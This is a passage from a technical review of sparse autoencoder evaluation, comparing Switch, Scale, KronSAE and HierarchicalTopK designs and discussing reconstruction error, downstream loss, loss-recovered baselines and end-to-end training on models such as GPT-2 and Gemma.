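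Fixing both width and L0 doesn't fully solve the problem. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used a toy model with known features to compare trained autoencoders with one that had the correct features built in. When L0 was set below the true number of active features, the trained autoencoders had lower error than the correct one because they blended correlated features into single latents, which lets one active latent represent several features. The correct autoencoder would therefore look worse on a plot of error against sparsity. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly reports an explained variance of 0.71 on synthetic data for autoencoders that missed all of the rare features in the long tail.

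### Switch autoencoders: cheaper per FLOP, worse per latent

The Switch SAE is probably the clearest case of a trick whose value depends on what one holds fixed. A small router computes a probability for each of $N$ experts and sends the activation to the most probable one, $i^*$:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{\text{router}}(x - b_{\text{router}})\big), \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i\, p_i(x)$$

$$\hat{x} = p_{i^*}(x)\, E_{i^*}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{pre}}$$

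Each expert $E_i$ is an ordinary TopK autoencoder without its own offset. Multiplying its output by the router's probability lets gradients reach the router, which could not otherwise learn from a discrete choice of expert. Mudide and colleagues also add a loss term that is smallest when every expert gets an equal share of the tokens.

The roughly tenfold compute saving mentioned earlier came from autoencoders of various sizes with 32 active latents, where the Switch versions had 8 or 64 experts. In a separate test at matched FLOPs, Switch autoencoders with two, four and eight experts beat TopK across the whole range of sparsity, and the improvement grew with the number of experts.

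The eight-expert version in that test has eight times as many latents as the baseline, but all 32 active latents must come from one expert. The number of possible active sets is therefore only eight times the baseline's, about $2^{352}$ against $2^{349}$, and far below the $2^{445}$ of an ordinary autoencoder with as many latents. By this crude count, the Switch autoencoder gains little from a looser bottleneck, so the width objection is weaker here than the number of latents suggests. Its advantage more likely comes from letting each expert specialize in some of the activations. Anyone who wants to inspect the result still has eight times as many latents to describe and store.

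At equal width, the same restriction becomes a handicap. Switch autoencoders with 16 to 128 experts had higher error than TopK, though for the most part they still beat the older ReLU and Gated designs. The size of the penalty depends on how one reports it. These are the fractions of variance explained by TopK and an eight-expert Switch autoencoder of equal width, both with 64 active latents:

| Where the activations come from | TopK | Switch | Drop in variance explained | Rise in error |
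|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 layer 8, residual stream | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.2 points | about 18% |
| GPT-2 layer 8, attention output | 0.846 | 0.803 | 4.3 points | 28% |
| GPT-2 layer 8, MLP output | 0.782 | 0.733 | 4.9 points | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B layer 12, residual stream | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.6 points | 15% |

Mudide and colleagues conclude that the loss is minimal on the residual stream and significant on attention and MLP outputs. Measured in points of variance explained, that's true. But the relative rise in error is of similar size everywhere, and the compute multiplier depends on ratios of error. (The first row is approximate because the published figures have only three decimals.)

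The experts in a Switch autoencoder may learn copies of the same latents, since no clean split exists between features that occur together and features that don't. One way to check is to count the latents whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another latent's. In one comparison, TopK autoencoders had essentially no such latents, while in Switch autoencoders they made up 5 to 10% of the total, with fewer at higher L0.

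However, duplicates alone probably don't explain the higher error. If error scales with width as it did in *Cross-Layer TopK*, losing 10% of the latents should raise it by only about 2%, and an 18% rise would require losing nearly two thirds of them. That scaling comes from a different kind of network, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that partial overlap between latents and the inability to combine latents from different experts matter more than duplicates. Mudide and colleagues did find a more general shift towards similar latents, as well as pairs of experts that largely overlapped.

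To check interpretability, Mudide and colleagues computed explanation scores for 1,000 random latents, based on predicting whether each latent would fire on a given passage. At matched FLOPs, Switch and TopK latents scored about the same. At matched width, predictions for Switch latents were correct more often than those for TopK latents on passages where the latent fired, but less often where it didn't. Mudide and colleagues think this is because Switch autoencoders have extra copies of common latents, which are easy to detect but prone to false positives. The check gives no sign that the compute saving makes individual latents harder to describe. It reveals little about the harm from duplication, because two copies of a good latent can both score well.

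### Other ways to save encoder work

A later comparison was less favourable to Switch autoencoders. *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also used layer 8 of GPT-2 and matched FLOPs by giving TopK 768 latents, against 24,576 for a Switch autoencoder with 32 experts. The Switch autoencoder still did not beat TopK on MSE. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier results, where a Switch autoencoder of the same size and number of experts came close to a TopK autoencoder with 24,576 latents. Differences in training are the most likely explanation. *Beyond Redundancy* reports that using a single expert was unstable in its own architecture, so its Switch baseline may have been weaker than the original.

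Xu and colleagues' alternative, the Scale SAE, runs two, four or eight smaller experts per token and picks the largest latents across all of them. It also learns to amplify the differences between each latent's encoder weights and the expert's average. At L0s of 32, 64 and 128, its MSE was 37 to 43% below that of the next-best method. The gain is large, but the setup makes TopK look weaker than it would in practice. A TopK encoder with 768 latents needs about 1.2 million FLOPs per token, while running GPT-2 up to layer 8 needs about 127 million. Using the full 24,576 latents would raise the total by less than 30%, so few people would accept such a narrow TopK autoencoder to save encoder compute. The differences between the Scale SAE and TopK were also much smaller on loss recovered than on MSE.

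KronSAE, the design by Kurochkin and colleagues that combines projections in pairs, keeps every latent available. It divides the projections into $h$ groups, each with $p$ of one kind and $q$ of another. A latent comes from one projection of each kind, $u$ and $v$, and has the value $\sqrt{uv}$ if both are positive and zero otherwise. Each group yields $pq$ latents from $p + q$ projections, so the encoder's main cost falls by a factor of

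$$\frac{pq}{p+q}$$

With $p = q = 4$, this halves the encoder's arithmetic.

Kurochkin and colleagues report that KronSAE can cut encoder FLOPs by more than 40% while losing less than 1% of explained variance, with both methods trained on the same number of tokens. This is a real saving only if KronSAE loses less explained variance than the ordinary autoencoder would if trained with 40% less compute. On the GPT-4 curve from the previous section, at $C = 10^{-5}$, that loss would be about 0.65 points, though this threshold is only a guide because the curve comes from another model. In the latest version of the paper, Kurochkin and colleagues claim to match strong baselines on explained variance per FLOP and describe the lower compute as a side benefit.

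The main evidence for KronSAE now comes from other measures. Its latents score at least as well as TopK's on two tests of written descriptions when $p$ is 2 or more. They also tend to show less absorption, a fault in which a broad latent fails to fire on some of its cases because a narrower latent covers them. The compute saved may be small in any case. On Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents, the encoder uses about 0.3 billion FLOPs per token, while running the language model up to its middle layer uses about 2 billion. If each run generates its own activations, cutting encoder compute by 40% reduces the total by roughly 5%.

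| Design | How it saves encoder work | Headline result on reconstruction | Other measures used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch SAE (Mudide and colleagues) | Runs one expert per token | Same MSE for about a tenth of the compute | Loss recovered, written descriptions |
| Scale SAE (Xu and colleagues) | Runs several small experts per token | 37–43% lower MSE at equal FLOPs | Loss recovered, written descriptions, similarity of latents |
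| KronSAE (Kurochkin and colleagues) | Builds latents from pairs of projections | Over 40% fewer encoder FLOPs for under 1% of explained variance | Written descriptions, absorption |

Some other designs get their savings from how the latents are structured. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes an autoencoder whose top level detects general concepts such as "dog". A small expert for narrower concepts such as "corgi" runs only when its parent latent fires. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) saves parameters by connecting each latent to only some of the activation's coordinates, and measures quality by relative reconstruction error.

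### A poor dictionary or a poor encoder?

All of these designs change the encoder, and reconstruction error can't distinguish a bad encoder from a bad set of latents. For a given decoder and at most $k$ active latents, the error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert z \rVert_0 \le k} \lVert x - W_{\text{dec}}\, z - b_{\text{pre}} \rVert_2^2\Big] + \text{amortisation gap}$$

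Reconstruction error has two parts. The first is the error that would remain if someone searched for the best combination of latents for every activation. It depends only on the decoder, which holds the dictionary of directions. The second, the amortisation gap, is the extra error from replacing that search with one quick pass through an encoder. A method that damages the encoder but learns equally good directions will have a higher total error, even though the latents are what most users want.

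Gao and colleagues measured part of this gap. They kept the decoder and the encoder's choice of active latents fixed, and adjusted only the strengths of those latents to minimize the error. The error fell noticeably for both ReLU and TopK autoencoders. The adjustments mostly raised the strengths in ReLU autoencoders, undoing the shrinkage caused by the L1 penalty, while those in TopK autoencoders were smaller and went in both directions. TopK kept part of its lead after the adjustment, so that part must come from better decoder directions or a better choice of which latents to activate.

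O'Neill and colleagues proved that some gap is unavoidable with the standard encoder when the data has more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active at once. The encoder's pre-activations are all linear functions of the input's $d$ coordinates, so they can vary in at most $d$ independent ways, however many latents there are. Applying a simple nonlinearity to each pre-activation can't recover every sparse combination of features, even when the true combination is recoverable in principle.

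One experiment tested how much inference matters by giving several methods the true dictionary for a small synthetic problem with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features at a time. A deeper encoder produced codes whose correlation with the true ones was nearly 10% higher than the standard encoder's. Starting from the standard encoder's output and optimizing the code for each input did even better. All the methods used the same directions, so the improvement came entirely from inference.

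Recomputing the best latent strengths can lower a trained autoencoder's reconstruction error without changing its dictionary. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* reports that this cut relative error by 0.024 but made inference 2.6 times slower in an autoencoder whose latents each connect to seven coordinates. For a dense autoencoder, the procedure, which picks latents one at a time, was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder. It works as an occasional diagnostic but is too slow to replace the encoder.

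*Beyond SAEs* (2026) finds that recomputing codes with better inference on a frozen decoder helps when the dictionary's directions are accurate but does little when they are wrong. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) finds consistent gains from better inference on frozen SAE decoders but identifies the dictionary as the main bottleneck. The amortisation gap therefore contributes to reconstruction error, but a high error can't generally be attributed to it.

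A more powerful encoder does not guarantee better latents either. *Beyond SAEs* also compares designs on DINOv2, an image model, with about 32 active latents. TopK and an autoencoder that selects its latents one at a time, by matching pursuit, both explained 96% of the variance, but TopK had about 3 duplicated latents on average and the matching-pursuit autoencoder had about 352. In language models, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), matching-pursuit autoencoders reconstruct better than standard ones but do worse on sparse probing and take much longer to train.

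O'Neill and colleagues got a more encouraging result on GPT-2 by training an autoencoder with a hidden layer in its encoder. Its normalized MSE was 0.055, against 0.061 for the standard design, and it used slightly fewer active latents. Judging by parameter count, the encoder's forward pass takes about eleven times as much compute with the hidden layer, which is a lot for 10% less error. On a test of written descriptions, though, the median score rose from about 0.6 to 0.83. Someone judging only by error might reasonably reject this encoder, but the description scores are a reason to look further. Because the decoder was also retrained, the experiment doesn't show whether the better score came from better inference or better directions.

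A fairer test of a trick that saves encoder compute would freeze both the trick's decoder and the baseline's, then recompute the codes for each. If the difference in error disappeared, the trick would have weakened only the encoder, and a user could fix that later for the activations they care about.

### One autoencoder for many sparsity levels

HierarchicalTopK, the method of Balagansky and colleagues, saves compute only if one wants good reconstructions at several values of L0. An ordinary TopK autoencoder trains at one value of $k$ and does worse when a user later changes it. HierarchicalTopK ranks the active latents by strength and averages the error over every cutoff up to a maximum $K$:

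$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from the $j$ strongest latents. Adding them one at a time gives all the partial reconstructions in a single forward pass.

One such autoencoder, trained on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents and $K = 128$, matched or beat separate TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders trained at $K = 32$, 64 and 128. This held for normalized MSE at every number of active latents up to 128. Above 128, BatchTopK worked better with the extra active latents.

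HierarchicalTopK saves essentially no time per training step. A step took 10.05 milliseconds, compared with 10.48 for OpenAI's original TopK code and 9.92 for a faster version of ordinary TopK that Balagansky and colleagues wrote. With equally good code, HierarchicalTopK is therefore about 1% slower. They timed these steps with a batch of 64, so the difference could change at the batch size of about 8,000 used in training. Someone who needs an autoencoder at one fixed L0 saves no compute unless the method also lowers the error at that L0.

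Someone who wants all three sparsity levels can train one HierarchicalTopK autoencoder instead of three TopK autoencoders, which cuts autoencoder training time by a factor of almost three. Total compute falls by less if the three TopK autoencoders would have shared their activations. In that case, using the Gemma figures above and including the language model, the three need about 2.9 billion FLOPs per token and the HierarchicalTopK autoencoder needs about 2.3 billion, a factor of 1.26. This factor grows with each additional sparsity level the user needs.

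## Language-model loss with the reconstruction spliced in

Reconstruction error treats inaccuracies in all directions of the activation equally, but some directions affect the language model's output far more than others. Downstream loss reflects this difference.

### How the measurement works

The experimenter first runs the language model on held-out text and records its probabilities for each next token. In a second run on the same text, the model computes as usual up to the autoencoder's layer. There the program swaps each activation $x$ for its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the remaining layers finish the pass. The simplest comparison is the rise in cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next:

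$$\Delta\text{CE} = \text{CE}(\hat{x}) - \text{CE}(x)$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The other common comparison is the KL divergence between the original probabilities $p$ and the new ones $q$, summed over every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}\sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct token, whereas KL divergence measures any change in the predicted distribution. Suppose the model originally gives "cat" 50%, "dog" 40% and "car" 10%, and splicing in the reconstruction swaps the probabilities of "dog" and "car". If the next token is "cat", the cross-entropy doesn't change, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats.

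Splicing in the reconstruction can also lower the cross-entropy. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found this at one attention site in Gemma-7B, and traced it to their text differing from the data Google had trained the model on. Replacing the activation with its mean lowered the loss there too, so the improvement can't be credited to the autoencoder. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports the same effect as apparently new, for an autoencoder with 64 active latents, and considers whether its method's use of the next token to select layers could explain it. KL can't fall below zero, so under KL these changes would count as departures from the original model.

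### Why equal squared error can do unequal damage

Write the reconstruction's miss as $\delta = \hat{x} - x$. For small misses,

$$\Delta\text{CE} \approx g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta, \qquad \text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$$

Here $g$ and $H$ are the slope and curvature of the loss with respect to the activation, and $F$ is the curvature of the KL divergence. Squared error is $\delta^\top\delta$. If $F$ is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a reconstruction error of length 0.1 adds 0.5 nats of KL in the first direction and 0.005 in the second, although the squared error is the same in both.

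Squared error can miss differences in reconstruction quality even when L0 is fixed. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have equal squared error and equal sparsity, yet each can be better than the other for some target. For example, suppose two autoencoders reconstruct the activations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, each using one latent per activation. The first returns $(0.8, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the second returns $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.8)$. Their squared errors are equal, but a later layer that reads only the first coordinate will do better with the second autoencoder.

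Experiments on GPT-2 small show how much the direction of an error matters. Researchers had found that replacing an activation with an autoencoder's reconstruction changes the model's predictions much more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance, and some called these errors pathological. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the test on about 2 million tokens with more realistic random directions, using the difference between two unrelated real activations or between two synthetic ones with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Errors in these directions changed the predictions far more than errors of the same length in uniformly random directions, and generally about as much as the autoencoder's own errors. The match was close at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers.

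The autoencoder's errors are probably not unusually harmful, at least at some layers. Because uniformly random errors do unusually little harm, a training trick that adds nearly uniform noise would look worse on MSE than on downstream loss. Lee and Heimersheim also found that KL barely rises for small errors and then grows roughly linearly with error size, so the damage depends on an error's size as well as its direction. Autoencoders trained directly on the model's output, the subject of the next section, have high squared error but low KL.

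### Loss recovered and its baseline

A rise of 0.2 nats means little to most readers, so many papers rescale it:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}(\hat{x}) - \text{CE}(x)}{\text{CE}(\text{ablated}) - \text{CE}(x)}$$

Ablation replaces the model's activation with an uninformative vector, either all zeros (zero ablation) or the average activation (mean ablation). An autoencoder that does no better than the ablation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Some papers still use zero ablation, including *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* and *VASAE* (2026). *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) instead divides the rise in loss by the model's original loss.

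In an invented example, a model has a loss of 3.0 nats. Zero ablation raises the loss to 13.0, and mean ablation raises it to 7.0. The baseline autoencoder raises it to 3.20, and one trained with a new technique raises it to 3.15.

| How the result is reported | Baseline | With the trick | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in cross-entropy | 0.20 nats | 0.15 nats | 0.05 nats |
| Loss recovered, zero ablation | 98.0% | 98.5% | 0.5 points |
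| Loss recovered, mean ablation | 95.0% | 96.25% | 1.25 points |
| Rise divided by original loss | 6.7% | 5.0% | 1.7 points |

Every row describes the same 25% cut in the added loss.

Zero ablation gives the most inflated scores for the residual stream because zeroing it raises the loss so much. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that Gemma-7B has an original loss of 2.54, which rises to 30.4 when the residual stream at layer 13 is zeroed. Guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.5, so an autoencoder that made the model do no better than uniform guessing would still recover 64% of the loss.

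Outputs of single components have the opposite problem, because the model often copes well without them. Suppose an autoencoder adds 0.02 nats at layer 20 of the same model:

| Site at layer 20 of Gemma-7B | Rise from zero ablation | Score for adding 0.02 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.030 nats | 33% |
| MLP output | 0.146 nats | 86% |
| Residual stream | 17.05 nats | 99.9% |

Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore suggest that the raw rise in loss may be more informative for comparisons across sites. They also consider mean ablation a better-justified baseline than zero ablation. An autoencoder with very few active latents returns little more than its learned offset, which should be close to the mean activation, so its score approaches zero under mean ablation but stays positive under zero ablation.

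Scores near the ceiling can also hide differences between methods. *C$^{2}$R* (2026), which uses the SAEBench code, reports full loss recovery at every sparsity level tested for all its methods except Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Loss recovered therefore can't distinguish between the other methods. The paper also reports a KL score.

### Pretraining compute as a yardstick

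Gao and colleagues propose comparing the loss of the model with the reconstruction spliced in to the loss of language models trained with less compute. Their 16-million-latent autoencoder recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss relative to zero ablation, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

These two figures are compatible because language-model loss falls slowly with compute. If the loss above a floor $e$ falls as compute to the power $-b$, the equivalent fraction of pretraining compute is

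$$f = \left(\frac{\text{CE}(x) - e}{\text{CE}(\hat{x}) - e}\right)^{1/b}$$

OpenAI has not published the numbers needed to check this for GPT-4, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose the intact model's loss is 0.4 nats above the floor, $b$ is 0.15, and zero ablation adds 10 nats. An autoencoder that adds 0.18 nats recovers 98.2% of the loss, and the resulting loss matches that of a model trained with about 8% of the pretraining compute. Halving the added loss raises loss recovered by only 0.9 points, to 99.1%, but raises the compute equivalent to 26%.

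This compute is the language model's, so going from 8% to 26% doesn't mean that a trick has cut the compute needed to train the autoencoder by a factor of three. Measuring that reduction requires the baseline autoencoder's scaling curve.

Leo Gao of OpenAI made the proposal in April 2024, in the comments on the forum post for *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024). He asked why the paper used zero ablation, which completely destroyed the loss in his experiments. He guessed that GPT-2 would recover 90% of GPT-4's loss by this standard, despite having a tiny fraction of its abilities, and suggested the equivalent loss of compute efficiency as a more natural measure.

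Neel Nanda, a co-author of the paper, agreed that zero ablation was "pretty sketchy" and said he preferred mean ablation, especially for the residual stream. He liked the compute measure but thought it would be a pain to get the scaling laws precise enough. The invented example supports his concern about precision, since changing $b$ from 0.15 to 0.10 moves the answer from 8% to about 2%, and changing it to 0.20 moves the answer to 16%.

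His co-author Arthur Conmy said they had used zero ablation mainly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work. He objected to the alternative because it required facts about smaller language models as well as the autoencoder, and because it didn't transfer well between sites. Splicing into an attention layer hardly affects the loss, while splicing into the residual stream affects it most, so the same compute penalty could reflect very different reconstructions.

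Gao replied that smaller models need little compute compared with the large one and that many model families already include them. He also thought that any measure based on reconstruction would be problematic across sites, because the information in different parts of a model varies in importance. Conmy then withdrew the point about transfer, because one could rescale the compute figure against an ablation baseline, just as loss recovered rescales cross-entropy.

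The objection that the compute equivalent is too expensive to measure still seems right for most research groups. They can afford a rough estimate by using a model family released in a few sizes, but the curve is not very informative unless those models share their data and training method. The compute equivalent is most useful for judging whether an autoencoder's reconstructions are good enough to replace the model's activations, which a score of 98.2% makes seem almost certain.

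### What rescaling can change

Nanda also pointed out that the choice of baseline didn't matter for the paper's main comparison. For one model, site and evaluation text, the denominator of loss recovered is a constant, so changing it rescales the vertical axis linearly and leaves the methods in the same order. The compute equivalent also preserves the order because it always falls as the loss rises, though not linearly.

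Converting the scores also leaves the compute multiplier unchanged, because methods that tie on one scale still tie on the other. But researchers should fit the scaling curve to the rise in loss or to one minus loss recovered, because a power law that fits the rise won't generally fit the compute equivalent, and the poorer fit could change the estimated multiplier.

The size of a gain in percentage points depends on the baseline, as the invented example showed, but the ratio of two autoencoders' added losses does not. If a paper reports loss recovered of 98.0% and 98.5%, the shortfalls are 2.0 and 1.5 points, so the second autoencoder adds 25% less loss than the first, whichever ablation served as the baseline.

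The rule about order has two exceptions. If ablation lowers the loss, as mean ablation did at the unusual Gemma site, the denominator is negative and better autoencoders get lower scores. Averaging over sites can also change the order. Suppose method A adds 0.01 nats at the layer 20 MLP output and 0.30 at the residual stream, while method B adds 0.03 and 0.10. B adds much less loss on average. But with Gemma-7B's zero-ablation figures, A averages 95.7% loss recovered and B averages 89.4%, because the small denominator at the MLP output magnifies the effect of B's added loss there.

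### TopK gains more on downstream loss than on MSE

Moving from MSE to downstream loss is a bigger change than any of these rescalings, because two methods with the same MSE can raise the language model's loss by different amounts. Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU, Gated and ProLU (an early relative of JumpReLU) autoencoders.

At 32,768 latents, TopK autoencoders had lower MSE than ReLU and ProLU autoencoders at a given L0, but were only comparable to Gated ones. At 131,072 latents on GPT-2 small, they raised cross-entropy less than all three. These two results are hard to compare directly because the widths differ, so a further test at an L0 of 128 is more informative. In that test, TopK autoencoders added less loss than the others at the same MSE. The researchers found the same pattern on GPT-4 but were less confident in those runs. One ProLU variant never exceeded an L0 of 25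 in the GPT-2 experiments, so its place in a comparison at 128 deserves little weight.

Shrinkage explains part of TopK's lead over ReLU. When Gao and colleagues readjusted the latent strengths, as described earlier, downstream loss fell along with squared error, but part of the lead remained. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that correcting shrinkage in an ordinary autoencoder removed only a small part of the Gated design's lead on loss recovered.

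Within a single design, MSE was a much better guide. With L0 fixed and only the autoencoder's size varying, Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between MSE and both KL and the rise in cross-entropy:

$$\Delta\text{CE} \approx \kappa\,\text{MSE}^{\,c}$$

If a trick leaves $\kappa$ and $c$ alone, both measures should give about the same compute multiplier. If it lowers $\kappa$ to $\kappa'$, as switching to TopK seems to, and the baseline's MSE falls as compute to the power $-b$, then ignoring floors,

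$$M_{\text{downstream}} = M_{\text{MSE}}\left(\frac{\kappa}{\kappa'}\right)^{1/(bc)}$$

With $bc = 0.1$, an autoencoder that adds 10% less language-model loss at equal MSE would multiply the apparent compute saving by 2.9, a factor that a comparison using only MSE would miss. Faster code that computes the same autoencoder shouldn't change $\kappa$, so MSE is probably adequate for testing it. A new activation function, or anything else that changes which errors the autoencoder makes, needs a downstream test.

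### High variance explained, poor predictions

The best recent evidence on this mismatch comes from Delisle and Tan, whose method sets aside the activation's dominant direction during training. They spliced autoencoders trained with and without the method into nine models. The method cut the added loss on Qwen-2.5-7B from 0.115 nats to 0.065, a 44% reduction, and on the other eight models by 0.6% to 10.6%. The comparison used one random seed and 256 sequences per model, so the smallest differences may be noise. In most of these models, then, the dominant direction made the autoencoder only modestly worse, however much it inflated variance explained.

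A personal research log from February 2026, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, gives a more extreme example. A TopK autoencoder with 8 active latents explained 96% of the variance at a middle layer of Pythia-410M, yet splicing it in raised the model's loss by about 76%. On the smaller Pythia-70M, an autoencoder explained only 81% of the variance but raised the loss less, by 66%. The squared reconstruction error per token was 3.7 times as large on the larger model, but that model's activations had 18 times the variance, so the fraction explained was higher.

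The comparison between the two models is weak. The author trained each autoencoder once, on only 10 million tokens, and the confidence intervals for the two losses overlap. The post reports the added loss as a percentage of the original loss, so its figures aren't comparable with the usual loss-recovered scores. Undertraining also accounts for at least part of the effect. With 32 active latents and 100 million tokens, the added loss fell from 29% to 8% on the larger model and from 27% to 10% on the smaller one, which reversed their order.

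In a follow-up run in the same post, the author trained the Pythia-70M autoencoder with 8 active latents on 50 million tokens instead of 10 million. Variance explained rose from 81% to 86%, which cut the unexplained share by 29%. The added loss halved, from 66% to 33%, and the confidence intervals for the two losses didn't overlap. This was a single run on a small model, but someone who judged the extra training by variance explained would have seen much less of its benefit.

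## Methods that train against the language model's loss

Ordinary training minimizes squared error, and downstream loss improves only as a side effect. Because reducing squared error does not always lower downstream loss, some researchers train directly against the language model's predictions. They can do this for the whole run or only at the end of an ordinary run, or they can keep the autoencoder fixed and adjust the language model around it. All three methods lower downstream loss, but how much compute they save depends on the target loss, and the results are sometimes worse on other quality measures.

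### End-to-end training

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argue that squared error makes an autoencoder spend latents on details that the language model barely uses. Their end-to-end method drops squared error at the autoencoder's own layer. At each training step, the program splices in the reconstruction, runs the remaining layers, and compares the resulting next-token probabilities $\hat{y}$ with the intact model's probabilities $y$:

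$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\lVert z \rVert_1$$

The gradient passes back through the later layers, whose weights stay fixed, and updates only the autoencoder. Training on KL rather than cross-entropy matters because cross-entropy would reward an autoencoder for improving on the original model's predictions, as the one in *ScopeSAE* did by 0.20 nats.

A reconstruction could also produce the right predictions by an unusual route, for example by exploiting something in a later layer that the model normally uses for another purpose. Braun and colleagues therefore tested a second version that adds the squared error at every later layer:

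$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $l$ is the autoencoder's layer, $L$ is the number of layers, and $a^{(k)}$ and $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ are the activations at layer $k$ without and with the reconstruction spliced in. They trained all three kinds on GPT-2 small, with 46,080 latents and about 410 million tokens, and picked out three autoencoders at layer 6 with similar downstream loss:

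| Training target | L0 | Latents in use | Rise in cross-entropy | Length of reconstruction relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 nats | 0.92 |
| KL | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 nats | 0.31 |
| KL and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 nats | 0.56 |

The KL-trained autoencoder needed fewer than half as many active latents as the ordinary one. At a fixed L0 between 50 and 300, both end-to-end versions increased the language model's loss by less than 45% as much as the ordinary one did.

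Judging by reconstruction error would lead to the opposite conclusion. The lengths in the last column are averages over all tokens after the first in each text. The KL-trained reconstructions were only 31% as long as the originals, so even if they all pointed in exactly the right direction, their squared error would be at least $(1-0.31)^2 \approx 48\%$ of the original squared length. The language model still works with such short reconstructions because it rescales activations before each layer uses them. The directions were also worse, so length explains only part of the error.

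Some of what the end-to-end autoencoders fail to reconstruct seems unimportant. At layer 10, Braun and colleagues found a cluster of latents that point away from the dominant direction of the activations. It contained 593 latents from the ordinary autoencoder and only 2 from the one trained on KL and later layers. The researchers replaced the activations' component along that direction with its value from an unrelated text, at every position after the first. This changed the model's predictions by a KL of only 0.01, so the ordinary autoencoder had apparently used hundreds of latents on something with almost no effect on the output.

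### The cost of the extra passes

End-to-end training took 11 hours 20 minutes at layer 6, compared with 4 hours 45 minutes for ordinary training on the same GPU. It took 3.3 times as long as ordinary training at layer 2 and 1.9 times as long at layer 10. The ratio falls at later layers because ordinary training must run more of the model to reach them, while the end-to-end gradient passes back through fewer layers.

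Measured by downstream loss, this was a good use of compute. Doubling the ordinary autoencoder's training data would have increased its training time to about 9.5 hours, but Braun and colleagues found that neither this nor raising its width to 76,800 noticeably improved its trade-off between L0 and added loss. A compute multiplier is hard to define here because no plausible amount of extra compute would let the baseline catch up. However, the baseline was a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, and stronger baselines narrow the gap.

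These timings also leave out the savings from sharing the language model's passes when ordinary training is run on several autoencoders at once. End-to-end training can't share passes in the same way, because each autoencoder changes the later layers' activations differently. Karvonen's 48-fold estimate for activation collection, mentioned earlier, assumes six autoencoders trained at a middle layer and counts a backward pass as two forward passes.

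The factor of 48 is an upper bound, as Karvonen says, and careful code could lower it. The second forward pass can start at the autoencoder's layer, and the backward pass can stop there. Because the model's weights are frozen, the backward pass needs gradients only for activations, which takes about half the usual compute. Together these savings reduce the factor to 24. Turning the final activation into probabilities adds some compute back, since ordinary training skips that step. For Gemma-2-2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, this raises the factor to roughly 35.

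The effect on total compute depends on the autoencoder's width, because the autoencoder's own arithmetic doesn't change. With the sparse kernels described earlier, these are rough totals for Gemma-2-2B when six autoencoders could have shared activations:

| Width | Ordinary training, FLOPs per token | End-to-end, FLOPs per token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 0.6 billion | 11.8 billion | 19 |
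| About a million | 5.1 billion | 16.3 billion | 3.2 |

Another practical drawback of end-to-end training is that the tokens in each batch are correlated, because it has to keep whole passages together to run the language model's later layers. Ordinary training shuffles activations from many texts, so each batch is varied.

### A short finetune at the end

Karvonen's alternative is to train on squared error as usual and switch to a mixed loss for the last 25 million tokens:

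$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{MSE} + \alpha\,\text{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}}$$

The program recomputes $\alpha$ for every batch and treats it as a constant when taking gradients. The raw sizes of the two terms differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000 depending on the model, the layer and the scaling, so a fixed weight would need retuning each time. With this $\alpha$, the value of the loss always equals the MSE, and the learning rate and any sparsity penalty can carry over from the main run. The gradient is

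$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE}}{2}\left(\frac{\nabla\text{MSE}}{\text{MSE}} + \frac{\nabla\text{KL}}{\text{KL}}\right)$$

so a 1% cut in KL counts for as much as a 1% cut in MSE. One side effect is that the training loss can't show whether KL is improving, and the experimenter has to track it separately.

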